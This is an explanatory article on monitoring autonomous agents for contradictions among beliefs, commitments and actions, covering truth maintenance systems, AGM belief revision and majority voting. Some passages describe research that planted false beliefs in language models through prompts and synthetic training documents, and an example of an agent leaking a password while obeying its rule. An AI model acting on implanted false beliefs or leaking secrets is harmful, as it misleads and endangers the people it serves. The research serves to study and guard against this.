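# Self-consistency monitoring in autonomous agents: detecting and resolving contradictions among beliefs, commitments and actions

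## What counts as a contradiction in an agent

An autonomous agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps and decides what to do next. Its beliefs, commitments and actions can contradict one another. Self-consistency monitoring means detecting and resolving these contradictions while the agent works. It uses ideas from truth maintenance (software that records the reasons for each belief), the logic of belief revision, and runtime verification, which checks a running program against written rules. Many current agents run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and this makes it harder to determine what the agent believes.

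Suppose an agent that buys office furniture orders chairs on Wednesday. It believes that the supplier has them in stock (b1) and that stocked items arrive in two days (b2), so it concludes that they will arrive on Friday (b3). It has also committed to never spending more than €500 in one day without Dana's approval (c1) and to having the chairs set up by Friday evening (c2). That afternoon the supplier writes that it will deliver nothing before Monday (n).

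### Four kinds of contradiction

The supplier's message first creates a contradiction among beliefs. A set of statements is satisfiable if they can all be true at once. For an order that went out on Wednesday, b1, b2 and n cannot all be true, although any two of them can. A supplier may have the chairs but deliver slowly (b1 and n), or deliver stocked goods quickly but have run out of these chairs (b2 and n). The conclusion b3 contradicts n directly, but dropping b3 alone doesn't resolve the contradiction, because b1 and b2 still imply it. If b2 were only that stocked items *usually* arrive in two days, n would be unexpected but consistent with b1 and b2.

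The message also creates a conflict between a belief and a commitment. If the agent accepts n and has nowhere else to buy chairs, it cannot get chairs into the room by Friday evening, so n makes c2 unattainable. A commitment here is anything the agent has undertaken to do, avoid or bring about, either by promising or by accepting an instruction. It resembles what philosophers call an intention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes as more than a predominant desire. The agent may badly want cheaper chairs without having any commitment about them. The philosopher Michael Bratman made the fit between intentions and beliefs a standard of rationality. According to his Strong Consistency Principle, as *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View* states it, an agent is open to criticism as irrational unless it can combine all its intentions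 into one consistent plan.

Two commitments can also clash. Suppose a second shop can deliver on Friday, at €640, and nobody can reach Dana until Monday. Then c2 requires the purchase and c1 forbids it. The agent could keep either promise alone, but the two are incompatible because of its beliefs about the price and Dana's absence. A monitor that compared only the wording of the promises would therefore miss the conflict.

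If the agent places the €640 order anyway, its action contradicts commitment c1. Two €320 orders on the same day would also break c1, though each is under the limit. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes the same problem, where purchases that each pass their own check together exceed the user's budget. Detecting this requires a running total of spending.

We can use one test for beliefs, commitments and actions by writing each belief as a statement, each commitment as the statement that the agent honours it, and each action as the statement that the agent took it. A set of these statements is a contradiction if the agent holds them all at the same time and no possible course of events would make them all true. A belief that the agent has since given up does not count, because the agent has changed its mind.

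Research has covered some rules for agents more than others. Barke and Murali list example rules and note which ones already appear in related work on agent reliability. Spending limits do, but Barke and Murali label as their own speculation the rule that an agent must not keep a belief after seeing evidence against it.

### What a monitor reads

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it makes a tool call, a request to run an outside function that, for example, places an order or writes a file. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, calls this software the agent harness and points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. The trace is the time-ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. Both Anthropic's guide and OpenAI's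 *Trace grading* also count the model's written reasoning as part of the trace.

A trace is good evidence of what the agent said and requested, but weaker evidence of what happened. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", when success depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

Actions are the easiest to identify, because the trace records the €640 order and its amount. Commitments take more work, because c1 may be in the agent's instructions and c2 in a chat message, both in ordinary prose, and somebody has to turn them into records that a program can check. Beliefs are the hardest. In philosophy, a belief is roughly the attitude of taking something to be the case, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, having one does not require thinking about it at the moment. For an agent, the working definition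 is a statement that the agent treats as true when it reasons or acts. With a language model, this definition can mean at least three different things.

A belief can mean an entry in memory, such as "stocked items arrive in two days," which the agent stored last spring and can look up. Fan and Lan (2026) found in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* that a component labeled "memory" may be a saved checkpoint, a log of events, a searchable store, the model's current context or a library of skills. A monitor attached to one of these will miss what is in the others.

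"Belief" can also mean a sentence in the context, the text the model reads as it produces its next words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes occurrent beliefs, which are active in the mind now, from standing beliefs, which are in storage, much like the distinction between context and memory. But the model doesn't necessarily take a sentence in its context to be true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts into the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B, and counted how often it acted on them as its own knowledge. Before any special training, the rate on simple questions was 0.09. When the model did go along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, saw similar behavior in a larger model, which used false facts from its prompt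 in its tasks but often abandoned them once a second model argued against them.

Both experiments used false claims, many of which the model had reason to reject. A supplier's letter about next Monday is different, but the lesson still applies to the chair example. "The supplier wrote that nothing will come before Monday" contradicts neither b1 nor b2. A contradiction arises only if the agent accepts n itself. A monitor that treats every sentence in the context as a belief will therefore raise false alarms, for instance when the agent reads a letter it has good reason to distrust.

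The third meaning is a disposition to answer in a certain way. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes P if it consistently outputs P, or text to the same effect, when asked directly about P. Sutradhar and Roger similarly use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it does". But a model can treat a claim as true when answering one question and as false when answering another. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on documents asserting that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this false law to solve physics problems. When asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, however, it correctly identified the law as false, so there may be no single answer to what it believes about gravity.

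Researchers still disagree about whether any of this amounts to belief in the full sense. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out the easy argument that it does: models know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. It then questions whether a model's internal states are beliefs at all. A monitor can work without settling this, but its reports have to state which of the three things it reads, because the findings differ. Suppose memory holds b1 and b2, the supplier's letter is in the context, and the model, if asked, still answers "Friday". A monitor that reads only memory finds no problem. One that reads memory and context together reports a possible clash. One that questions the model gets the answer "Friday" and has to compare it with the letter to detect the problem.

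### The five steps

Whatever it reads, a complete monitor has five jobs.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | With the chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Trace, memory, instructions | Dated statements of belief, commitment and action, each with its source | b1, b2, b3, c1, c2, and later n with the supplier's letter as its source |
| Detect | The statements on record | A verdict: satisfiable or not | Not satisfiable once n comes in |
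| Trace to a source | The clashing statements and the reasons on record for them | A conflict set, ideally with no member to spare, and the origin of each member | b1, b2 and n; b3 falls away because it rests on b1 and b2 |
| Repair | The conflict set and a rule for choosing | A changed belief, commitment or plan, or a blocked action | The agent gives up b1 or b2, and b3 with it |
| Report | The conflict, its origin and the repair | A message or log entry for the people responsible | Dana learns what clashed, what the agent changed and what is still open |

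The steps usually have to run more than once. Giving up b1 and accepting n makes the beliefs consistent again but leaves c2 unattainable, and the next round has to resolve that new contradiction.

What the monitor records determines what the later steps can find. Barke and Murali want it to keep, for each fact, where it came from, when the agent observed it and whether later events have weakened it. Their example is a calendar agent that checks someone's availability early in a conversation and books the meeting much later, relying on a result that may no longer hold. They also warn that the same run can yield different logs, and that a rule may hold in one log and fail in another. The limit in c1 has this problem, because whether the agent has broken its commitment can depend on whether a purchase counts on the day of the order or on the day the shop charges the card.

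Logic alone can detect a contradiction once the statements are in a form that a program can process. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) translate each answer a model gives into a logical formula, add it to the facts of the case and run a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. If they could before the latest answer was added but no longer can, that answer introduced the contradiction. The error may still lie in an earlier answer that had not conflicted with anything until then, so tracing the contradiction to its source is a separate step.

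The options for repair depend on whether the agent has already acted. Before it acts, the monitor can block the action, request missing evidence or make the agent plan again. Afterwards, there may be little it can repair. Once the agent has taken a step such as sending an email, submitting an order or disclosing private information, Barke and Murali would have it abort, restart or hand the matter to a person.

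### Majority voting under the same name

In language-model research, "self-consistency" usually refers to a way of getting a better answer to a single question. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, but they sampled 40 lines of reasoning instead of one, with some randomness so that the lines differed, and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

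*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why majority voting works. If each independent sample is right more than half the time, the majority is almost certain to be right once there are enough samples. Voting can produce the right answer even when a model is right only 30% of the time, provided its wrong answers are spread over many values. If the wrong answers agree with each other, voting only makes the mistake look more certain.

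All of this concerns many answers to one question, but a monitor compares answers to different questions, where the vote is little help. Suppose we ask the purchasing agent two questions and draw 20 samples for each. When we ask whether the chairs will arrive by Friday, 13 of the answers are yes, based on b1 and b2. When we ask whether the supplier will deliver anything before Monday, 16 are no, based on the letter. Both counts are correct and both majorities are clear, but the majority answers contradict each other, because the chairs come from that supplier and can't arrive by Friday if it delivers nothing before Monday.

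Asking every question within each sample does not solve this problem. Suppose three samples each answer whether the chairs are in stock, whether stocked items take two days, and whether the chairs will arrive on Friday. The first answers yes, yes, yes, the second yes, no, no, and the third no, yes, no. Each sample is internally consistent, but taking the majority answer to each question, two to one every time, produces a contradiction in which the chairs are in stock and stocked items take two days, yet the chairs will not arrive on Friday.

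Salla and colleagues measured how often a model's answers contradict one another. They gave models bundles of related questions about one set of premises, such as a meeting schedule. A model might answer that two meetings can overlap, and later that the room never exceeds its capacity, even though the overlap would overfill it. When DeepSeek-R1 answered each question once, the answers were jointly satisfiable in 56% of bundles. Voting over 20 samples per question raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, but joint satisfiability only to 63%. Checking the answers with a solver and repairing the conflicts raised joint satisfiability to 94%, with accuracy at 85%. This gain in satisfiability is partly built in, because the method revises or drops answers that fail the solver's test, and the score is the share of bundles that pass such a test. The accuracy figure is better evidence that the repairs did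 no damage.

### Consistent and still wrong

The main reason to monitor consistency is that a contradiction proves something is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. If b1, b2 and n cannot all be true, at least one of them is false, whatever the state of the warehouse. But consistency does not prove that beliefs are true. *Are language models rational?* takes truth to be the standard for belief, so a false belief is defective even if it meets every demand of coherence.

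Slocum and colleagues deliberately gave Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs by training it on some 40,000 synthetic documents for each false claim. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. They then set tasks that depended on the claim without stating it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. The trained models often applied the false claim in all three kinds of task and defended it when a second model argued against it. An agent that believes cakes bake at 450 °F, sets its oven to that temperature and budgets for the resulting wear has no contradiction for a monitor to find, even though its cakes burn.

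The same gap appears when researchers look for beliefs inside a model's internal activity. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) expects many internal structures to satisfy the coherence conditions that current methods search for, and concludes that coherence alone cannot identify which are beliefs. It also asks for accuracy and for evidence that the model uses the representation. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* scores accuracy and logical coherence separately because neither can substitute for the other.

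An agent can act consistently and still behave badly if its instructions are bad or incomplete. Barke and Murali imagine an agent whose rule is to answer each email from a certain sender. It reads the email, leaks a password, and sends the reply. The agent has followed its rule, and no other rule forbids leaking passwords. They suggest forbidding everything except reading and answering emails, so that the leak would break a rule and a monitor could flag it.

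## Recording the reasons for beliefs

An agent that gives up b1 should also give up b3, because b3 rests on b1 and b2. To do that, it needs a record of which beliefs rest on which, and a truth maintenance system (TMS) keeps one. The TMS in Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) stored a justification for each belief, naming the other beliefs it rests on, and used the justifications to find the assumptions behind any belief. According to McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990), Doyle's MIT thesis made the TMS an independent module that could serve problem-solving programs in general. The name is a little misleading, because a TMS checks whether a belief has support, not whether it is true. Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" the less deceptive name.

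*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes how the problem solver and the TMS divide the work. The problem solver holds all the agent's knowledge of chairs and suppliers and draws the inferences. It passes each inference to the TMS as a justification, such as "b3, because of b1 and b2". The TMS then works out which beliefs have support and returns the result. It treats beliefs as symbols without meaning, so it cannot work out that Friday comes before Monday. The problem solver has to detect that b3 and n clash and pass this to the TMS as a justification whose conclusion is a special "contradiction" node.

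### In and out

Doyle's system, as de Kleer summarizes it, keeps a node for every belief the agent has considered and labels each node *in* or *out*. A node is in if the agent currently has a valid reason to believe it and out otherwise, so labeling a belief out doesn't mean the agent believes the opposite. For example, before the agent has looked into the matter, "the chairs are in stock" and "the chairs are not in stock" are both out.

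A justification has an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when every node on the in-list is in and every node on the out-list is out. The out-list allows the agent to believe something by default, until it finds a reason not to. Three more nodes let us write the chair example this way:

- x1: the chairs are not in stock.
- x2: stocked items do not arrive in two days.
- x3: the supplier's message is wrong.

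The agent believes b1 as long as x1 is out, and b2 as long as x2 is out. Once the message comes, it also believes n as long as x3 is out. Doyle calls such beliefs assumptions, because their current justification depends on some other node being out. Belief b3 is not an assumption, because its justification has only b1 and b2 on its in-list and an empty out-list.

Now suppose the agent phones the warehouse on Wednesday morning and learns that it is empty. This gives x1 a justification, so x1 comes in. The justification for b1 required x1 to be out, so b1 goes out. That removes the only justification for b3, so b3 goes out too. b2 stays in because nothing it depends on has changed. If a carrier's tracking page had also given Friday as the delivery date, b3 would have had a second justification and stayed in.

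The TMS also rejects circular support. Suppose the agent writes "chairs arrive Friday" in its calendar because of b3, and later reads the calendar entry as a reason to believe b3. Each belief then justifies the other. Without a rule against circles, the agent would keep both even after the news from the warehouse. Doyle's system requires every chain of reasons to end outside the circle, so the agent drops both.

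### From a contradiction back to its assumptions

In the original story nobody phones the warehouse, and the agent has only the supplier's message. When n comes in, b3 is still in, and so the contradiction node comes in as well. The TMS then starts dependency-directed backtracking:

1. It follows the justifications backwards from the contradiction to b3 and n, and from b3 to b1 and b2. The assumptions at the end of these paths are b1, b2 and n.
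2. It picks one of them as the culprit, here b1.
3. To push b1 out, it needs a node on b1's out-list to come in. It therefore gives x1 a new justification with the remaining assumptions, b2 and n, on the in-list.
4. x1 comes in, b1 and b3 go out, and the contradiction goes out with them.

The new justification is sensible. If stocked items arrive in two days and nothing will come before Monday, the chairs are not in stock.

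| Node | Believed because | Before the message | When it arrives | After backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1: in stock | x1 is out | in | in | out |
| b2: two-day delivery | x2 is out | in | in | in |
| b3: arrives Friday | b1 and b2 are in | in | in | out |
| n: nothing before Monday | the message came and x3 is out | out | in | in |
| Contradiction | b3 and n are in | out | in | out |
| x1: not in stock | b2 and n are in (added in step 3) | out | out | in |
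| x2: no two-day delivery | no reason yet | out | out | out |
| x3: message wrong | no reason yet | out | out | out |

If the supplier writes again on Thursday to say the first message went to the wrong customer, x3 comes in and n goes out. x1 then loses its justification, and b1 and b3 come back in without the agent deriving Friday again.

How the agent records a belief determines whether the TMS can ever treat it as a culprit. If the agent had recorded n with nothing on its out-list, n would be a premise, and only b1 and b2 could be culprits. The procedure has no principle for choosing between b1 and b2, a problem the next section covers. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the early systems worked well enough in practice but lacked a theory for judging whether their changes of belief were rational.

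The older alternative was chronological backtracking, in which a program undoes its most recent choice when it hits a contradiction. If the agent's latest assumption before the message was that Dana's phone number is still correct, the program would drop that first, which would not resolve the contradiction. De Kleer counted the wasted work in an artificial puzzle with three two-way choices, each of which set off a very long calculation. Testing every combination took 24 long calculations, and chronological backtracking took 14. Eight of those 14 were avoidable, mostly because the program had already done the same calculation and thrown away the result.

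### Keeping several views side by side

After backtracking, the agent believes that the chairs are out of stock. Slow delivery fits the evidence equally well, but it is no longer among the agent's current beliefs. Doyle's system can describe only one consistent state at a time, which makes it awkward to compare two. De Kleer ran into this problem while writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that each component works and predicts what the circuit should do. When the measurements disagree with the prediction, the program needs to compare several possible faults before choosing what to measure next.

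His assumption-based TMS, or ATMS, replaces in and out with a different kind of label. An *environment* is a set of assumptions. A belief b holds in an environment E if b follows from E together with all the justifications on record, J:

E, J ⊢ b

The label of b lists the smallest consistent environments in which b holds. De Kleer requires a label to be sound (b follows from each environment listed), consistent (no environment listed leads to a contradiction), complete (every other consistent environment that supports b contains one on the list) and minimal (no environment on the list contains another). He calls conflict sets nogoods and stores them in a separate database.

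For the chairs, let S be the assumption that the stock record is right, D that the two-day rule holds, and L that the supplier's letter is right.

| Belief | Label before the letter | Label after it |
|---|---|---|
| b1: in stock | {S} | {S} |
| b2: two-day delivery | {D} | {D} |
| b3: arrives Friday | {S, D} | {S, D} |
| n: nothing before Monday | none | {L} |
| x1: not in stock | none | {D, L} |
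| x2: no two-day delivery | none | {S, L} |
| Conflict sets on file | none | {S, D, L} |

The letter leaves the existing labels unchanged. It adds new ones and a single conflict set, which stops the ATMS from combining all three of S, D and L. That leaves three consistent views: {S, D}, where the letter is wrong, {S, L}, where delivery is slow, and {D, L}, where the chairs are out of stock. The agent can work in all three at once. "The chairs will miss Friday" follows from n, so it has the label {L}. If the agent trusts the letter, it therefore knows that commitment c2 is at risk before it has decided whether b1 or b2 is wrong.

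When a new justification comes in, the ATMS takes one environment from the label of each supporting belief, merges them, and does this for every possible combination. De Kleer works through a case where one supporting belief has the label {A, B}, {B, C, D} and the other has {A, C}, {D, E}, with {A, B, E} already on file as a conflict set. Merging gives four candidates:

- {A, B, C} stays.
- {A, B, D, E} goes, because it contains the conflict set {A, B, E}.
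- {A, B, C, D} goes, because {A, B, C} already covers it.
- {B, C, D, E} stays.

If this changes the conclusion's label, the ATMS repeats the procedure for every belief that depends on the conclusion. If the conclusion is the contradiction node, the ATMS records the surviving environments as conflict sets and removes from every label any environment that contains a conflict set.

### What each version costs

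Doyle's system stores one status per belief, in or out, and does most of its computation when something changes. Resolving one contradiction can create others, and a belief may switch between in and out many times before the system reaches a stable state. The ATMS does its computation earlier, when it adds a justification. Afterwards, it can check whether a belief holds under a set of assumptions by testing whether any environment in the belief's label is a subset of that set.

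The number of environments can become unmanageable, since n assumptions form 2ⁿ possible sets. That is 8 for the chairs and more than a million for 20 assumptions. De Kleer nevertheless considered the method practical for 1,000 assumptions. The ATMS records only the smallest environments, and in many problems a few small conflict sets rule out most of the rest. He argued that the ATMS would have to consider all 2ⁿ sets only if the problem had that many solutions or the justifications were cleverly constructed to force it.

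But labels can grow exponentially in ordinary circumstances, even if they stay far below 2ⁿ. Suppose a conclusion needs ten intermediate beliefs, and the agent has two independent sources for each. That takes only 20 assumptions and 21 justifications, yet the conclusion's label has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments, one for each way of choosing the sources. With 30 intermediate beliefs, it has more than a billion. Confirming every belief with a second source is otherwise a good habit, but it leads to this growth.

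Removing a justification also takes a lot of computation. If the justification contributed to a conflict set, the ATMS may have to delete that set, restore larger sets that the deleted one had made redundant, and recompute labels throughout the database. De Kleer advises attaching an extra assumption to any justification that the agent might want to withdraw. The agent can then withdraw the justification by contradicting that assumption.

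An agent that has to place one order by five o'clock needs a single set of beliefs to act on, so Doyle's version is the more natural choice. The ATMS is worth its overhead when the agent must compare explanations, for example when deciding whether to ask the supplier about stock or about delivery times.

### Subtasks that outlive their reasons

Both versions can only withdraw beliefs that have a justification. Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, studied a common way that agents accidentally form beliefs that can't be withdrawn like this. They used Soar, a framework for building agents out of if-then rules. A Soar agent divides its task into subtasks, divides these further, and gives each one its own store of beliefs. One agent flies a simulated fighter aircraft using more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten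 levels deep.

This pilot chooses a defensive attack when enemy planes outnumber friendly ones. Counting them requires it to remember planes it has seen and exclude civilian ones, so it stores the count as what Wray and Laird call an assumption, a belief that persists until some rule removes it. If an enemy plane then flees, the TMS does not change the count, because the count has no justification that could fail. The pilot therefore continues its defensive attack, even though the two sides may now be equal in number.

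Soar already had a partial remedy. It recorded the facts that led the agent to start a subtask, and deleted the subtask if one of them changed. It did not record facts that the subtask used later. Suppose the purchasing agent starts a subtask to hire someone to assemble the chairs, looks up the delivery date (b3) halfway through, and settles on Friday afternoon. Because b3 was not one of the facts that led the agent to start the subtask, the Friday appointment remains when b3 goes out.

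The Soar group at the University of Michigan first tried giving every assumption in a subtask its own justification. In a flight simulator this at least doubled the agent's running time, and memory use kept growing, so they dropped the approach. Dynamic Hierarchical Justification is cruder but uses less time and memory. Whenever a subtask stores an assumption, Soar traces the higher-level facts behind it and adds them to one list for the whole subtask. If any fact on the list changes, Soar deletes the subtask and everything in it. The purchasing agent would add b3 to the assembly subtask's list when it settled on Friday, and would delete the subtask when b3 was removed. The agent could then start again for Monday, but it would have to repeat work that was still valid, such as comparing assemblers' prices.

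Wray and Laird compared agents that used the old fixed list with agents that used the new one. In a blocks world, a simulated table with a gripper arm, each agent built a three-block tower from 981 starting positions. In a smaller version of the flight simulation, a lead pilot and a wing pilot flew a ten-minute patrol about 50 times under each system. The figures below are averages, with the old system first.

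| | Blocks world | Lead pilot | Wing pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules the agent needs | 188 → 175 | 591 → 539 | 591 → 539 |
| Times a rule fired | 720 → 856 | 2,438 → 2,064 | 16,540 → 6,321 |
| Processor time (ms) | 413 → 392 | 1,683 → 1,030 | 12,576 → 2,175 |

The agents needed fewer rules because their designers no longer had to write rules for cleaning up stale assumptions across levels. The gains in speed are harder to attribute to the method. Moving the pilots to the new system meant modifying about 40% of their rules, and one of these changes stored steering commands where every subtask could access them. The wing pilot then stopped issuing the same command twice, which accounts for much of its improvement. In the blocks world, the agent made 141 decisions per tower instead of 87 because it kept restarting deleted subtasks. It still finished slightly faster, but only because its new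 rules were faster to match, and Wray and Laird don't expect that to carry over to other systems. Restarts also delayed the pilots' missile launches, which came 0.95 seconds after an enemy entered range instead of 0.27.

None of these figures is a count of contradictions. The most direct evidence about contradictions is a small demonstration in which a block suddenly moved under the one the gripper was about to put down. The old agent failed, while the new one, with the same knowledge, dropped its plan and chose another. Beyond that, the guarantee against contradictions comes from the design and covers only those between a subtask and the levels above it. Two assumptions within the same subtask can still contradict each other unless the agent has a rule to catch them.

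The method also limits what a subtask can remember. A pilot that needs to know where it last saw an enemy plane has to store the position at the top level, where Soar never deletes anything automatically, so stale entries become a problem there instead. Deleting a subtask also does not undo its actions. Wray and Laird give the example of a cook who has to rush an injured child to the hospital and should turn off the stove first. The purchasing agent would likewise need a separate rule for canceling the assembler.

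### When the reasons are missing

Wray and Laird point out that their methods need an inference engine that records a justification for every belief. Soar can do so because it tracks which rule fired and which beliefs matched the rule's conditions. A language model keeps no such record. It can write a reason for its answer, but that reason is more generated text, and nothing ensures that it names what the answer depended on.

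Either kind of error can leave the agent holding b3 after b1 goes out. Suppose the model writes "Friday, because stocked items arrive in two days" and omits b1. The TMS records b2 as the only reason for b3, so b3 stays in when the warehouse turns out to be empty. Or suppose the model cites b1 and b2 but took the date from an old order confirmation in its context. When b1 goes out, the TMS correctly withdraws b3, but the model still answers "Friday" if asked again.

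De Kleer also calls it crucial that the problem solver attach statements with the same meaning to a single TMS node. A language model may write "arrives Friday" in one place and "two days after the order" in another. If these become separate nodes, withdrawing one does not withdraw the other. The model or some other program must also recognize that b3 and n conflict. A later section describes using a solver for this.

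The harness, the software around the model, can supply some reliable justifications. If a small program calculates the delivery date from the stock record and the two-day rule, the harness can log both inputs without asking the model for its reasons. It can do the same for the running total of the day's spending. When the model reaches a conclusion in prose, the harness can log everything in the context at the time, but then any change to the context would put the belief in doubt.

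## Choosing which belief to give up

Doyle's system could trace the contradiction to b1, b2 and n, but it had no principle for choosing which of them to drop. The theory of belief revision sets conditions that a rational choice must meet. Its standard version, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) recounts. A legislature faces a similar problem when it wants to abolish a rule that several other provisions jointly imply.

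### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that is closed under logical consequence, which means that K contains everything that follows from it. This is written K = Cn(K), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of a set A. The purchasing agent's K contains b1, b2 and b3. It also contains ¬n ("not n"), the belief that the supplier will deliver something before Monday, because that follows from b3.

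There are three ways to change K:

- **Expansion**, K + p, adds p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
- **Revision**, K * p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Expansion by n would ruin the agent's beliefs. K already contains ¬n, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so K + n would include the belief that Dana has approved a €5,000 sofa. Revision avoids this by making room for n first. The Levi identity, which comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision as a contraction followed by an expansion:

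K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise by n, the agent first gives up ¬n, which means dropping b3 and at least one of b1 and b2. Then it adds n.

AGM requires any rational revision to satisfy six basic postulates.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent accepts the new information. |
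| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds nothing except the new information and what follows from it together with the old beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If the new information contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | The agent ends up with a contradiction only if the new information contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K * p = K * q | The wording of the new information makes no difference. |

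Two supplementary postulates cover information that comes in parts. Superexpansion is K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q. Subexpansion is the converse, (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q), and applies only if K * p does not contain ¬q. If the supplier also promises to refund the delivery fee, and this is consistent with what the agent believes after accepting n, the two postulates imply that the agent ends up with the same beliefs whether it revises by both statements at once or revises by n and then adds the refund.

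### What logic leaves open

Success puts n into the agent's new beliefs, and Closure and Consistency then prevent it from keeping both b1 and b2. None of the postulates determines which one the agent gives up. If we consider only b1 and b2, the largest subsets that do not imply ¬n are {b1} and {b2}, which AGM calls remainders. A selection function picks the best remainder or remainders, and the agent keeps only what the chosen ones have in common. If the function picks one remainder, the agent keeps the belief in it and loses the other. If it picks both, the agent loses both beliefs because the remainders have nothing in common.

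This procedure is called partial meet contraction. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that, on closed belief sets, it yields exactly the contractions that satisfy their basic postulates, so the postulates allow all three outcomes.

The postulates also allow much worse choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that, whenever new information contradicts its beliefs, keeps only the new information and its consequences. This agent would forget Dana's phone number on receiving the supplier's letter, yet it satisfies the postulates. Inclusion does not rule this out, because K + n contains every sentence. Vacuity does not apply, because K contains ¬n. So the two postulates that seem to protect old beliefs have no effect when there is a contradiction to resolve.

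### Ordering beliefs by entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least useful first. He called this ranking epistemic entrenchment. We write p < q if q is more entrenched than p, and p ≡ q if they are equally entrenched. Among other rules, the ranking must be transitive. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because the agent cannot give up q and keep p. The conjunction "p and q" must be at least as entrenched as its less entrenched half, because giving up that half is enough to give up the conjunction.

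When an agent gives up p, it keeps another belief q exactly when p < (p ∨ q), meaning that it trusts "p or q" more than it trusts p alone. Suppose the purchasing agent trusts the two-day rule (b2) more than the stock record (b1), so b1 < b2, and these two beliefs are its only grounds for ¬n.

1. Together, b1 and b2 imply ¬n, so ¬n is at least as entrenched as b1, the weaker of the two. Since ¬n has no other support, we can set ¬n ≡ b1.
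2. b2 implies "¬n or b2", so that disjunction is at least as entrenched as b2.
3. Therefore ¬n < (¬n ∨ b2), and the agent keeps b2.
4. It cannot also keep b1, because the two would imply ¬n again.

Reversing the order of b1 and b2 reverses the result, and the agent's next step changes with it.

| Ordering | Gives up | Concludes | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 < b2 | b1 | The chairs are out of stock | Look for other chairs |
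| b2 < b1 | b2 | Delivery is slow | Ask about a courier |
| b1 ≡ b2, and the agent picks both remainders | b1 and b2 | At least one of them was false | Ask the supplier which |

Finding the right ordering is difficult. Gärdenfors would generally keep laws of nature over single facts, because laws explain more. By analogy, the agent should keep the two-day rule and drop the stock record. But if it stored the rule last spring and read the stock record this morning, an ordering by date would have it drop the rule instead. Almeida and Casals criticize AGM for offering little guidance on getting such preferences from users, data or experts. They also note that a single fixed ranking can misrepresent beliefs whose importance depends on context.

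### Beliefs that an agent can store

A closed belief set is infinite. If the agent believes that the chairs are in stock, it also believes that the chairs are in stock or Dana is in Lisbon, that the chairs are in stock or Dana is in Oslo, and so on. Levi defended this idealization by reading the belief set K as everything the agent ought to accept given its beliefs, including consequences it hasn't thought of. A real agent can store only a belief base, which is a finite set of beliefs it holds in their own right, and derive others when it needs them.

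The beliefs an agent stores in its base affect later revisions. One agent might store b1 and b2 and derive b3 when asked. Another might store all three, perhaps because it saved "chairs arrive Friday" as a note. Both have the same beliefs, since b3 follows from b1 and b2. When the warehouse tells them that the chairs are not in stock, both give up b1. The first agent can no longer derive b3, so it stops expecting the chairs on Friday. The second still expects them, because it stored b3 separately and b3 contradicts nothing else in its base. If it had recorded a justification for b3, it would have given up b3 along with b1.

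Bases also make it easier to see which beliefs the agent has to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a *kernel* for p as a set of beliefs that implies p but would not if any belief were taken out. To give up p, the agent has to remove at least one belief from every kernel. The only kernel for ¬n so far is {b1, b2}. If the base also contained a carrier's notice that the chairs will arrive on Friday, the notice would be a second kernel by itself, and the agent would have to give it up as well as b1.

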